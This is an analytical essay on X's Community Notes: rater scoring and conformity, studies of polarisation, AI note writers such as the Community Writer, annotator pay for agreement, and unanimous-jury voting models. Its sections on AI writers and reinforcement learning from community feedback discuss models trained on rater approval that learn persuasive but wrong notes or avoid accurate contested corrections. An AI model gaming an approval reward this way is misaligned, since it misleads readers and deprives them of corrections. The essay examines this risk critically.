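A new contributor starts with a "Rating Impact" of zero and may rate notes but not write them. According to the rule quoted by Social Media Today, the score rises when a contributor rates a note before it has a verdict and the verdict later matches the rating, and it falls when the verdict is the opposite. Twitter announced that contributors may start writing notes when they reach five points. Writers can lose that right if raters reject at least three of their last five notes.

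Contributors earn no points for rating notes that never get a verdict. Suppose a rating that matches the verdict adds one point and a mismatch subtracts one. A contributor whose honest ratings match 90% of verdicts needs to rate about six notes with verdicts to reach five points, while one who matches 60% needs 25. Only about 15% of notes get a verdict, so a contributor who picked notes at random would have to rate about 42 notes in the first case and about 167 in the second.

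A related score determines which raters the main scorer drops. *Contributor helpfulness scores*, in the Community Notes documentation, defines it as the share of a rater's early ratings that matched the verdict, minus a heavy penalty for endorsing abusive notes. The main scorer runs in two rounds, and the second leaves out anyone below 0.66. A contributor who matches 60% of verdicts could therefore keep rating without affecting the second round.

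In X's defence, a note needs support from both camps to be rated "helpful", so a high score partly reflects skill at spotting notes that persuade the other side. But the scoring works badly for accurate notes that one camp rejects, such as those about the Los Angeles vote count. A rater who endorses such a note gains nothing if raters don't reach a verdict, and loses points if the note is rated "not helpful".

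### Evidence that minority raters moved

Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, studied ratings from June 2022 to May 2023 and treated 1 October 2022 as the date the scoring took effect. X does not publish its estimates of raters' viewpoints, so they estimated each rater's position every week by rerunning X's algorithm on all the ratings up to that week. The larger camp fell on one side of zero on the viewpoint scale and the smaller camp on the other.

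The smaller camp's share of raters fell from 41.6% before the cutoff to 36.2% after it. Its members also moved towards the centre, with their average distance from zero falling from 0.522 to 0.413.

Because new users kept joining, the team also followed a fixed cohort of 1,202 users from August 2022 to January 2023. They measured the rank correlation between these users' ratings and how closely each rater's viewpoint matched the note's. It fell from 0.792 before the cutoff to 0.525 after it, which means that viewpoint predicted their ratings much less well.

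The size of the shift depends on which version of X's code the team used. Among people who were rating before October, the smaller camp's share fell by 6.6 percentage points with the 2022 code and by 3.0 points with the 2025 code. Among newcomers, it changed by less than one point with either version.

Minority raters also turned away from divisive subjects. Among 1,052 established users, the share of ratings going to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points for minority raters relative to everyone else. Their total activity did not fall, so they were rating other notes instead. The scoring rule may explain this, since a contested note seldom gets a verdict and rating it therefore seldom earns a point.

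The share of posts whose first note ended up "helpful" also rose less on controversial topics (from 6.1% to 12.6%) than on others (from 6.2% to 19.9%). Both may have risen because X relaxed its definition of "helpful" around the same time. The gap is weaker evidence than the change in what minority raters chose to rate, because the American midterm elections fell in the weeks after the cutoff and raters seldom agree on election notes. The topic classification was also rough, counting climate as uncontroversial and the rivalry between the footballers Messi and Ronaldo as controversial.

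### A model of the rater's choice

Alimohammadi and colleagues explain these changes with a model of a single rating. The rater forms a private opinion of the note, r, and guesses the outcome the platform will settle on, m. Straying from that outcome carries an expected penalty, because it may cost the rater standing. The rater then picks the rating that best balances honesty against the penalty. If both costs grow with the square of the distance, the best choice is a weighted average:

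chosen rating = ρ × r + (1 − ρ) × m,

where ρ is the weight on private opinion, between 0 and 1. The model assumes that ρ falls as notes become more controversial.

Suppose a rater thinks a note deserves 0.9 but expects it to end up at 0.2. With ρ at 0.8, the rater chooses 0.76, which is closest to "helpful". With ρ at 0.4, the rater chooses 0.48, which is closest to "somewhat helpful". On X, that rating can make a note less likely to be published.

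The team proves that if everyone rates honestly, X's estimate of each note's helpfulness approaches the true value as ratings accumulate. If raters conform, the estimate for at least one note settles on a wrong value, and more ratings do not correct it. Conformity also shifts the estimates of raters' viewpoints, so minority raters with mild views appear on the majority's side of zero. A cross-group rule depends on those estimates to tell whether both camps support a note.

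However, conformity is an assumption of the model and was not measured. The assumption that raters conform most on controversial notes also fits X's rules poorly, because raters face no penalty on a note that gets no verdict. A cautious rater does better to skip a controversial note than to misreport their opinion of it. Minority raters' attention to controversial notes fell, which fits skipping better than misreporting.

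Alimohammadi and colleagues also point out that the algorithm's average squared error in predicting ratings a week ahead rose by 76% after the cutoff. But conformity should usually make ratings easier to predict, because raters who conform partly replace their own opinions with a shared target. A rush of unfamiliar raters and notes may better explain the increase.

### The case that lower polarisation is a benefit

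In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) found a similar change after an earlier reform and considered the change an improvement. The reform took place on 28 February 2022, when Twitter replaced the 84% rule with the cross-group algorithm. The researchers compared the eight months before that date with the seven months after it, using 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors.

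Raters' estimated viewpoints became less sharply divided into two camps, including among people active in both periods. The team also built a network directly from the ratings, linking raters to the authors whose notes they clearly liked or disliked. In this network, raters became more critical of each other, but their criticism followed the two camps less closely. The share of hostile links rose from 0.320 to 0.390, while a measure of how neatly the network splits into two opposed blocs fell from 0.740 to 0.649.

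Bertani and colleagues suggest that the new rule encouraged people to look past their usual loyalties when judging notes. If so, the notes should have improved. Ten outside evaluators judged each of 160 randomly chosen notes, and the average score, on a scale from −100 to +100, rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.155). The sample also included notes regardless of their verdicts, so it tests what volunteers wrote and provides little evidence about whether the new rule selected better notes.

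They suggest that hostility rose because a "not helpful" rating is an easy way to earn Rating Impact, since finding one flaw takes less work than checking every source. But Twitter introduced the five-point requirement only in September 2022, the last month of their data, so the requirement can explain little of the rise.

Their data end the day before Alimohammadi and colleagues' cutoff, so polarisation was already falling before the new scoring took effect, and some of the later decline may continue that trend. Alimohammadi and colleagues also found a small, sudden drop in polarisation at the cutoff, which a steady trend would not produce, but the programme was changing in other ways in the same weeks.

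### Separating convergence from conformity

Neither study has a control group of raters unaffected by the change. Twitter announced the scoring alongside plans to admit more contributors and show notes to more people. *Twitter is making its crowdsourced fact-checks visible to all U.S. users* dates the full American launch to around 6 October. Elon Musk bought the company the same month and laid off much of its trust and safety staff. Following a fixed cohort removes the effect of who joined, but its members may still have reacted to the new owner, the larger audience or the different mix of notes.

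The timing of the scoring's rollout also fits poorly with the claim that scoring moved raters towards the majority, though it doesn't rule the claim out. According to a Community Notes announcement quoted in BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*, only new contributors had to earn the right to write notes until 21 December 2022, when the company extended the requirement to everyone. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared established raters with newcomers between October and January and found that only the established raters moved towards the majority, although they were exempt from the requirement for most of that time. However, newcomers may have rated strategically from their first day, which would leave no shift to detect, and established raters may have reacted to the announcement.

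The delay also allows a better test. On 21 December, some established contributors already had enough points to keep writing, and others did not. If only those without enough points moved towards the expected verdicts afterwards, the scoring would be the likely cause.

That test would not show whether the movement did any harm unless researchers also checked the notes' accuracy independently. Raters who are learning from the other side should change their ratings mainly where their own camp was wrong, while raters who are conforming should abandon correct judgments as readily as mistaken ones.

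X's public data also allow a comparison between ratings made before and after a note has a verdict, because the later ratings earn no points. Raters who conform only for the points should return to their own camp's view once the verdict is known. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, found that ratings polarise when a note goes on display. People with views like the note author's become more favourable, and those with opposing views become less so. This is consistent with raters conforming for points, but display also attracts new raters, so a test would have to follow the same people before and after.

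*Endorsement Without New Evidence* (2026) compares votes in online communities with the comments attached to them and finds that peripheral members defer most to a visible consensus. Raters on X tick reasons for their ratings, so researchers could use those reasons to check whether raters in the minority who changed sides had found specific faults.

There is good evidence that ratings became less tied to raters' viewpoints during 2022. The evidence that scoring caused this is much weaker, and it does not show whether raters gave up mistaken views or correct ones. Raters also moved away from controversial notes, which is a loss whatever their motive, because those notes need ratings from both sides.

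### Very active raters and short-lived verdicts

In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) analysed about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million volunteers and found that 20% of the volunteers supplied about 80% of the ratings. They inferred political leanings from how people rated notes on posts by Republicans and Democrats. The most active tenth of raters was also the most polarised. Its two political clusters scored 4.17 on a measure of separation, compared with 2.80 for the least active tenth.

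This result is evidence against a strong version of the conformity argument. If scoring raters against the consensus steadily reduced disagreement, the raters X has scored most often should be the least polarised. But many of them probably passed five points long ago, so they may now feel little pressure to conform.

Nudo and colleagues then reran X's algorithm without the most active raters. Removing the top ten took 4,587 of 152,565 displayed notes (3%) off display. When they removed the top 10,000, still under 1% of raters, only 69% of the notes judged "not helpful" before or after the removal got that verdict both times. Part of the change comes from having fewer ratings, regardless of who gave them, because X's formula requires stronger support for notes with fewer ratings. The simulations also allowed changes to old verdicts that X would normally have locked.

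Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2% of 43,782 notes that X displayed between November 2022 and June 2024 later lost their "helpful" status and disappeared. Notes on health and politics were more likely to disappear than others. Ratings rose by 39% when a note went on display, and by 90% for notes that later disappeared.

They attribute many of the disappearances to a backlash from raters whose views oppose those of the note's author. When they reran the algorithm without those raters, the notes that had disappeared gained the most in estimated helpfulness. But removing a note's opponents would almost certainly raise its score, so the result shows whose ratings lowered the scores, but it doesn't show that those ratings were wrong. Some notes that barely passed on early ratings would also have fallen back below the threshold without any backlash.

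Organised campaigns can influence ratings. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Get Noted* (2025) describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note on one of its own posts on X. The note refuted the post's claim that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. It had reached "helpful" status in about three hours, and lost it about a day later. The reporters found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and another.

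These reversals also make raters' scores less reliable. A sound early rating can fail to match the final verdict because a campaign, or the absence of a few very active volunteers, changed the outcome.

### Paying annotators for agreement

Companies that hire people to rate AI answers can create the same incentive through pay or dismissal. The pressure may be stronger there, because an annotator who must label every item can avoid disagreement only by changing the answer, while a volunteer on X can skip a contested note.

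*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses a contract that pays annotators more when their average agreement passes a threshold. In its model, the chance of agreement is (1 + cη) / 2, where η is the annotator's diligence and c is a positive constant. Someone who answers at random agrees half the time, and more diligent people agree more often. If the company measures agreement against other annotators, the model fails on items that most people get wrong, because more diligent annotators agree less often on those items.

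Suppose again that a chatbot reply cites a nonexistent court case, and that each of five annotators has a 30% chance of noticing. The company pays a bonus for matching the majority label. If the other four annotators answer honestly, one who notices the fault and reports it has a 35% chance of getting the bonus, because at least two of the others must report it too. Staying silent gives that annotator a 92% chance.

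When five annotators answer honestly, a majority reports the fault in only 16% of cases, but at least one annotator reports it in 83%. A reviewer who examined every disagreement would therefore see most of these faults. If all five instead answer to earn the bonus, none of them reports the fault, and the company sees that they all agree.

Dismissing annotators for low agreement with the majority does similar damage, even if nobody changes an answer. Suppose one item in ten contains a fault like this, and two annotators match the majority on 80% of the other items. One notices every fault and matches the majority 75% of the time overall, while the other notices none and matches it 81% of the time. A 78% cutoff would remove the better annotator.

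OpenAI screened for annotators who agreed with each other at a high rate, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), while another team favoured those who agreed with experts. Scoring annotators against expert-checked answers removes the reward for guessing what other annotators will say, provided the experts catch the faults that most annotators miss.

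## AI note writers that must win agreement from human raters

The developer of an AI note writer on X has much the same incentive as an annotator who is paid for matching the majority. X lets an AI writer submit more notes as raters accept more of them. The developer therefore has reason to predict how raters will judge each draft and drop those they are unlikely to accept.

### Admission, quotas and feeds

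X's interface lets an AI writer fetch posts that may need a note, test a draft, submit it, follow its ratings and delete it. A new writer must pass three checks on its 50 most recent notes before any of its notes go to raters. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and at least 98% must pass an abuse classifier. The third check uses ClaimOpinion, a small language model that X trained on past ratings and verdicts to predict whether raters will find a note helpful. At least 30% of the new writer's notes must score higher than the weakest fifth of displayed notes. Miller and colleagues report that 65 accounts started this process and 32 went on to submit notes for rating.

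An admitted writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate. The hit rate is the writer's displayed notes minus its rejected notes, divided by its total notes. A hit rate of 5% allows 15 notes a day, 10% allows 50, 15% allows 200, and 20% or more allows the maximum of 500. If raters rejected at least eight of the writer's last ten notes that received a verdict, the quota drops to two.

The main version of the hit rate covers the last 14 days and leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so writers aren't penalised for choosing posts that few people see. An undecided note with ten or more ratings stays in the total and lowers the hit rate. The quota therefore penalises writers for contested notes, even when the notes are correct.

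An AI writer that takes on a divisive subject could lose a third of its displayed notes. Suppose it submits 400 notes a day on uncontroversial subjects with a hit rate of 20%, so X displays 80 of them. It then adds 100 accurate notes a day on a divisive subject, with a hit rate of 5%. If all the notes get enough ratings to count, the overall hit rate falls to 17% and the quota to 320. With the same mix of subjects, X would then display about 54 of its notes a day.

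X sorts candidate posts into four feeds by how much demand there is for a note. It measures demand from users' requests and other signs, such as people asking the chatbot Grok whether a post is true. The smallest feed has the roughly 430 posts a day in most demand, and the largest has about 24,400. A writer needs a hit rate of at least 5% to use anything beyond the smallest feed. The larger feeds also have newer posts, with a median age of about three hours in the largest and ten hours in the smallest.

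### One post's path through the Community Writer

Most AI-written notes come from the Community Writer, which X runs itself. Its six accounts wrote more than 90% of all AI notes in September 2026, according to DiResta (2026) in *Briefing*. The Community Writer uses the same interface as outside developers and has the same quotas.

When a post with a false claim enters the largest feed, the Notable Post Model, a small neural network, first estimates whether the post will end up with a displayed note from any writer. It bases the estimate on the post's text, its author's history and how people have engaged with it. Only 17.1% of all posts in that feed get past this step.

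Two versions of Grok then research the post on the web and on X. One is the general model Grok 4.20, given a detailed prompt. The other, CN Grok, has extra training on what people previously found helpful in Community Notes. Either can decline to write a note if the post is not misleading or good sources are lacking. Otherwise, each writes up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion picks each model's best.

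The drafts then go through three filters, which Miller and colleagues call rejectors:

- The Helpfulness Rejector is a Grok model trained to predict whether raters will accept a note on the post in question. Its threshold is looser when demand for a note is higher.
- The Recent Context Rejector compares the draft with the Community Writer's 100 latest displayed notes and with its 100 latest failures, meaning notes that raters rejected or that the Community Writer deleted because of their ratings. It blocks drafts that repeat a specific pattern from the failures.
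- The Screenshot Rejector looks at images of the post and of the cited pages, and checks whether the sources support what the note says about a photo or video.

Of the three, only the Screenshot Rejector is mainly a check on evidence.

If a draft passes, the Community Writer submits it to human raters. From the third rating on, a Deletion Model predicts every minute whether the note is still likely to be displayed. The model uses rating counts from three groups of raters, sorted by viewpoint, so it can detect disagreement between the groups. If display is unlikely, the Community Writer deletes the note, and raters can no longer see it. If the note stays up without being displayed, the Community Writer considers revising it after one hour and again after three.

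The table tracks posts from each feed over 28 days in June 2026. A post can appear in more than one feed because it enters the smaller feeds as demand grows.

| Feed | Posts | Passed the Notable Post Model | Posts with a draft | Posts with a submitted note | Posts with a displayed note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 11,995 | 11,995 | 6,938 | 1,969 | 206 |
| Second | 64,627 | 55,840 | 41,922 | 12,496 | 988 |
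| Third | 181,702 | 98,858 | 69,857 | 14,124 | 1,361 |
| Largest | 682,889 | 116,649 | 76,787 | 8,981 | 946 |

In the largest feed, the Community Writer submitted a note on only 12% of the posts for which it had a draft, so its own filters stop far more drafts than human raters see.

### More displayed notes for fewer ratings

In the same period, the Community Writer produced 52% of all displayed notes while using 22% of all ratings. It got about 3.8 times as many displayed notes per rating as all other writers combined. Its notes accounted for 55% of the views of displayed notes, partly because they came early. On posts where both the Community Writer and someone else proposed a note, the Community Writer's note was first 60% of the time, excluding cases where it deleted its own note.

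Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had no note proposed by a person. Miller and colleagues conclude that AI writers add coverage, though some volunteers may have stayed away because an AI note was already there. Other figures support their conclusion. The number of notes displayed per day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, found that people kept writing roughly 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew from almost nothing to about 8,000.

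Measuring displayed notes per rating favors a writer that avoids disagreement, because ratings of an undecided note lower the score even if the note was right. The Community Writer is less exceptional when measured by the share of its notes that are displayed. DiResta reports that this share is about 9% when deleted notes are counted, which is similar to other leading AI writers and lower than some of the most prolific human writers.

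### Where a contested correction can drop out

Judging by its design, the Community Writer probably drops some correct notes on contested subjects before anyone rates them, but Miller and colleagues do not report that it avoids these subjects.

The Notable Post Model learns from past posts, labelled by whether they received a displayed note. A false post on which every accurate note deadlocked gets the same label as a post that never needed a note. The 29 posts about the Los Angeles vote count would all be labelled as not worth writing about. The model also drops many posts on which people did reach agreement. The largest feed contains 73.4% of the posts on which a human-written note was displayed, and only 55.8% remain after filtering, a loss of about a quarter. The loss is probably larger where a correct note would have deadlocked, since the model is trained to find posts where notes succeed.

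The Deletion Model could have a stronger effect. The accurate correction in the earlier worked example needed 144 ratings to pass under X's formula. The Deletion Model learns from the first 30 ratings a note receives and can delete a note after three, so it may well delete such a correction long before it has enough ratings to pass. The deleted note can then join the list of failures that the Recent Context Rejector uses to block similar drafts.

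Other parts of the design work against this. The Notable Post Model doesn't run on the smallest feed, so a contested post skips that step if enough people ask for a note. The Helpfulness Rejector also becomes more permissive as demand rises. A viral political falsehood is likely to attract requests, so the Community Writer may eventually reach it, though often hours later.

The paper's breakdown by topic is some evidence against the strongest version of the inference. Across ten topics, AI writers contribute widely to displayed notes, mostly on posts where nobody else proposed one. Human-written notes often do well on subjects that move fast or require nuance. But the breakdown covers only notes that raters accepted, so it omits corrections that the Community Writer dropped or deleted. X could settle much of the question by publishing the same breakdown for filtered-out posts, rejected drafts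 and deleted notes.

The Los Angeles case is also evidence that AI writers do not avoid every divisive subject. DiResta found that AI writers produced 13 of the notes on the rumour without human help. The rumour spread during the weeks that Miller and colleagues measured, when the Community Writer was by far the largest AI writer, so it probably wrote some of the 13. All 13 passed whatever filters their writers used, and raters then deadlocked on them.

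Outside researchers could test the Deletion Model because X has released its training code. They could run the model on the early ratings of accurate notes that X never displayed, and count how many of those notes it would have deleted. Miller and colleagues have already applied the model to other writers' past notes, but they did so to compare the quality of writers, not to look for lost corrections.

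### Comparing AI notes with human notes

Purnell compared 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts with 392,451 notes by people, all written between September 2025 and March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. It also displayed AI notes more often than human ones on divisive subjects, at 15.8% against 5.7% in politics and 13.2% against 7.1% on war and conflict.

Purnell takes this as a sign that AI writers can extend corrections to contested topics. The evidence supports this better for politics than for war. AI writers' political notes were displayed 12% less often than their average note, while people's political notes were displayed 36% less often than theirs. For notes on war, the gap was 27% for AI writers and 20% for people. AI writers' smaller gap on politics may mean that they phrase political corrections more persuasively, but it may also mean that they choose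 the political posts on which raters are most likely to agree.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* compared 1,614 notes from a single AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Comparing notes on the same posts largely removes the effect of choosing easier posts. X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human notes, but it lets AI writers work only on posts that users have already flagged, so most of the human notes came first. The median AI note had 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, and X's formula makes it harder for notes with few ratings to be displayed.

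Among notes with at least 30 ratings, X displayed similar shares of the AI notes (27.9%) and the human ones (27.0%). Raters rejected 0.6% of the AI notes and 4.6% of the human ones. When the researchers recomputed the scores using only raters who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had a higher average helpfulness score (0.21 against 0.18), but the difference in how many would be displayed could have been due to chance.

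On the same post, the AI notes annoyed fewer people, but it isn't clear that they were displayed more often. After adjustment for differences among notes and raters, the AI notes' advantage on the 0-to-1 rating scale was about 0.10 among left-leaning and neutral raters and about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Under a rule that requires agreement across groups, extra approval from one side does little to get a note displayed. These results suggest that choosing suitable posts accounts for a good part of the twofold gap that Purnell found, though they come from one AI writer, and the accounts in Purnell's study may have done better.

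That AI writer is also prompted to skip a post if it is unsure whether a note is needed, and to aim for notes that people with different viewpoints would approve. Skipping a post when evidence is weak is sensible, since a wrong note does harm. But the comparison can't show how many good corrections this caution prevented, because it includes only posts for which the AI wrote notes.

Purnell also tried to estimate how many AI notes fail for lack of ratings. Of 22,499 undecided AI notes, Purnell classes 7,040 as under-reviewed and attributes the remaining 69% to a filter for polarised ratings. That share is uncertain because the study describes the filter in one passage as blocking notes that only one side has rated, and in another as blocking notes that a sizeable minority opposes. More raters would help in the first case but might not in the second.

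The study projects that full review of the 7,040 notes would put 6,193 more on display. It applies each writer's success rate among notes that reached a verdict, which ignores the many notes that stay undecided despite plenty of ratings. At the 27.9% display rate for AI notes with at least 30 ratings, the gain would be about 2,000.

### An election fact-checking bot

*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) describes an AI note writer that DiResta built for the American midterm elections. The bot looks for requests for notes on election posts, searches for evidence and drafts corrections, using several models that check each other's work. DiResta approves each note before it goes to raters.

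Finding evidence was a problem before any rater was involved. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, and election officials often answer rumours on Facebook or X, where the bot may not be able to read their replies. It often has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat what officials have already published. On election day, the people who know what happened are also busy running the election.

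Speed can make this worse. In the first hours of the Los Angeles rumour, Grok called the supposed zero-vote update anomalous, though it said the data might be incomplete. It gave accurate information only after corrections appeared online. Some volunteers cited Grok's early answers in notes defending the false claim. An AI writer that relies on the same search results can therefore write a note that is well worded but wrong, so raters have good reason to wait before accepting it.

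But better evidence does not solve the second problem. DiResta concludes that, as in Los Angeles, an accurate and neutrally worded correction may still fail to win raters' agreement on intensely partisan subjects. A developer who wants a high hit rate therefore has a reason to avoid those subjects, even though an election bot is meant to address them.

### Training models on the community's ratings

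In June 2025, before X admitted its first AI writer, Li and colleagues proposed training note-writing models on ratings. Several of them had worked on Community Notes at X. Their method, reinforcement learning from community feedback, adapts RLHF, which often relies on a small group of labellers choosing between pairs of answers.

The method first trains a reward model to predict how different types of raters would rate a note. It then combines these predictions into an expected value for the note's intercept, the score X uses to decide whether to display the note. Finally, it trains the writing model to produce notes with a higher expected intercept. The writing model can train on many drafts without taking volunteers' time. CN Grok's extra training also draws on what people previously found helpful.

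Li and colleagues argue that AI writers can respond faster and cover many more posts than volunteers, while people still decide what readers see. That human check is valuable. The Columbia Journalism Review found errors in AI-written notes, such as a reference to Donald Trump as a "private citizen", but raters had kept the faulty notes it describes from being posted.

However, this kind of human control is only a veto, because raters can't approve a good note that the AI writer never submits. Volunteers often fill this gap by writing notes themselves. Of the posts with a displayed note in June 2026, 30% had no note proposed by an AI writer. If AI output discourages volunteers, as Li and colleagues fear it might, this protection will weaken. Purnell's monthly totals were steady up to March 2026, which is reassuring for that period.

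Li and colleagues also warn that too many notes could overwhelm raters. The Community Writer avoids much of this by filtering and deleting its own notes, which saves ratings but puts contested corrections at risk. They also warn that models could learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong, since raters don't always recognise accuracy. They expect a model that only maximises the predicted score to write in a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. They suggest rewarding some variety in style and research, and having two AI models argue for and against a note to help raters judge it.

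Neither suggestion deals with a correct note that one camp refuses to accept. The reward model could help, because it predicts the ratings of different types of raters separately. Two notes can have the same low expected intercept, one because everyone finds it mediocre and the other because half the raters love it and half hate it. A developer could send notes that the model predicts will divide raters to a fact-checker, instead of training the AI note writer to stop writing them.

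### Accuracy, neutral wording or avoidance

A reward for agreement can produce all three. Suppose a model drafts two notes on the Los Angeles rumour. One says the claim is false and Pratt received 21,870 votes in the update. The other says only that news sites sometimes update candidates' totals at different times. Both are accurate, but suppose the first has a 5% chance of being displayed and the second has a 30% chance. Training for agreement favours the second, although a reader could read it and still believe the count was rigged.

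Whether the model avoids the subject depends on the penalty for failure. If the penalty for an undisplayed note is a tenth of the reward for a displayed one, and declining carries no penalty, writing a note raises the model's expected reward only when the chance of display is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the blunt note is the only useful one, the model should decline to write it. Accuracy affects this calculation only to the extent that raters reward it.

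Purnell's data on why raters dislike notes show the clearest gains in wording. Raters can give several reasons for a "not helpful" rating. Combining those reasons with the share of "not helpful" ratings gives the following rates across all ratings:

| Complaint | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Argumentative or biased | 6.7% | 11.8% |
| Opinion or speculation | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Incorrect | 10.1% | 11.2% |
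| Note not needed | 16.1% | 15.0% |

Raters called AI notes biased just over half as often as human notes, but called them incorrect almost as often. These complaints measure accuracy imperfectly, because a partisan rater can mark a true note as incorrect. They also cover only notes that someone submitted and rated.

The "not needed" complaints suggest that AI writers are not too cautious in general. Purnell gives examples of accurate notes that missed the point, such as one explaining the origin of a meme in a post that was plainly a joke. An AI writer can write too many notes on harmless posts and still write too few on divisive ones, because it learns from raters' verdicts to avoid disagreement but only partly learns which falsehoods matter.

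As a direct test, the Community Writer could submit a small random sample of the drafts that the Helpfulness Rejector turned down, much as it already picks 10% of posts at random for a possible second note. Fact-checkers would judge the same drafts without seeing the ratings. If most proved wrong or pointless, the filter would be saving volunteers' time while blocking few useful notes. If many were accurate but split the raters by camp, X would have a first estimate of how many correct notes the filter keeps from raters.

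## Juries that must be unanimous

Raters on X can block a note without having to answer the people who support it. A juror in an American felony trial has a stronger veto, because one vote in 12 can prevent a verdict. But jurors have to discuss the case before they give up, so research on juries helps separate the effect of a veto from the effect of discussion.

### If every juror votes on their own evidence

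Suppose each of 12 jurors independently reads the evidence correctly with probability 0.8 and votes accordingly, without discussion. A guilty defendant gets 12 guilty votes with probability 0.8¹², or 6.9%, and an innocent defendant gets them about once in 244 million trials. If convicting a guilty defendant counts as the correct judgment, the suppression rate is 93.1% and the pollution rate is practically zero.

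If seven votes were enough, the same jurors would convict 98.1% of guilty defendants and 0.4% of innocent ones. With equal numbers of guilty and innocent defendants, unanimity would be the better rule only if a wrongful conviction were more than 230 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, compared with ten times in Blackstone's ratio.

The loss grows with the size of the panel. Three such jurors would all vote to convict a guilty defendant 51% of the time, and six would do so 26% of the time. In *Accuracy of Verdicts under Different Jury Sizes and Voting Rules*, Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2019) modelled size and threshold together and concluded that a jury should be either small and unanimous or large and not unanimous. Parisi and Singh likewise found that enlarging a unanimous jury makes a verdict less likely and, on balance, less often correct. A company that adds annotators to a unanimous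 panel to be more careful can therefore expect to lose more correct labels.

### Why a juror might vote against the evidence

The 6.9% figure is based on the assumption that jurors ignore how their votes affect the verdict. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, asked how jurors would vote if they considered that effect. In their model, jurors vote at the same time without talking, and the defendant is acquitted unless every juror votes to convict.

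Suppose again that there are 12 jurors, and that guilt and innocence are equally likely before the trial. Each juror sees a private clue that is 80% likely to be right, and wants to convict only if the probability of guilt is above 90%. The vote of a juror whose clue points to innocence changes the outcome only if the other 11 all vote guilty, since otherwise the defendant goes free anyway. If the other 11 are voting on their clues, the juror should reason as though there were 11 clues to guilt and one to innocence. Each clue to guilt multiplies the odds of guilt by four and each clue to innocence divides them by four, so the odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, and the juror should vote guilty.

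But if everyone reasons this way, all 12 vote guilty whatever they have seen, and the other votes carry no information. A juror with a clue to innocence should then put the probability of guilt back at 20% and vote to acquit. In equilibrium, where no juror can do better by changing strategy alone, jurors with clues to guilt vote guilty, and those with clues to innocence vote guilty with some probability σ between 0 and 1.

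Each juror then votes guilty with probability 0.8 + 0.2σ if the defendant is guilty and 0.2 + 0.8σ if the defendant is innocent. A juror with a clue to innocence starts from odds of guilt of 1 to 4, and each of the other 11 guilty votes multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two probabilities. The juror has no preference between the two votes when the final odds are exactly 9 to 1, which corresponds to the 90% standard:

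(1/4) × [(0.8 + 0.2σ) / (0.2 + 0.8σ)]¹¹ = 9.

The solution is σ = 0.576, so jurors whose evidence points to innocence still vote to convict 58% of the time. The table compares the results with those of honest voting. It also includes jurors who think the two errors are equally bad, and so want to convict whenever guilt is more likely than not.

| Rule and behaviour | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted |
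|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, honest votes | 6.9% | under 0.001% |
| Unanimity, strategic votes, 90% standard | 34.5% | 0.7% |
| Unanimity, strategic votes, 50% standard | 62.8% | 13.9% |
| Seven of 12, honest votes | 98.1% | 0.4% |

Strategic voting makes unanimity less wasteful, but it also removes much of its protection for the innocent. Under either standard, requiring seven votes out of 12 gives fewer errors of both kinds than requiring unanimity. Jurors under the seven-vote rule also have no reason to vote against their clues, because a vote changes the verdict only when the other 11 jurors split six to five in favour of guilt. The odds of guilt are then 16 to 1 if the juror's own clue points to guilt, and 1 to 1 if it points to innocence.

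Adding jurors does not fix this. Under the 90% standard, as the jury grows, the share of guilty defendants convicted falls towards 30% and the share of innocent ones convicted rises towards 0.8%. A unanimous guilty vote looks more convincing when it comes from more jurors, so jurors with doubts more often vote guilty anyway. Under majority rule, wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions both become rarer as the jury grows, with their rates approaching zero, as in Condorcet's theorem.

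In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen calls the work "an abstract mathematical model and not a claim about how people actually reason" and notes that it leaves out deliberation. He did not offer it as a case for abolishing unanimous verdicts.

### Mistrials and discussion

Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, added two features of real trials to the model, one at a time, and reached the opposite conclusion. If a mistrial is possible, or if jurors can communicate, honest voting can be an equilibrium under fairly general conditions. Unanimity then minimises trial error better than any other rule.

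Mistrials matter because a lone vote to acquit leads to a hung jury, and perhaps another trial, rather than an acquittal. A juror's vote can also matter when the other 11 vote to acquit, because a guilty vote would prevent the acquittal. In the worked example, if the others vote honestly, a juror whose clue points to innocence is four times as likely to face 11 votes to acquit as 11 votes to convict. If an unnecessary mistrial is equally bad whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, that juror does better by voting honestly too.

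Requiring unanimity makes verdicts more accurate but less frequent. Twelve honest jurors who never talked to each other would reach a verdict in only 6.9% of trials, so a court would need about 15 trials on average to settle one case.

A hung jury seldom ends a case, but it often leads to something other than a second trial. *Criminal Jury Decision Rules* (2008) cites an American Bar Association estimate that prosecutors retry about a third of cases that end in a hung jury. *Nonunanimous Acquittals* (Povilonis, 2026) relies on data in which prosecutors dismissed 21.6% of such cases and about 31% ended in guilty pleas. Curtis Flowers, a Mississippi man accused of four murders, was tried six times and spent about two decades in prison. Two of the trials ended in hung juries, and courts overturned the convictions from the other four.

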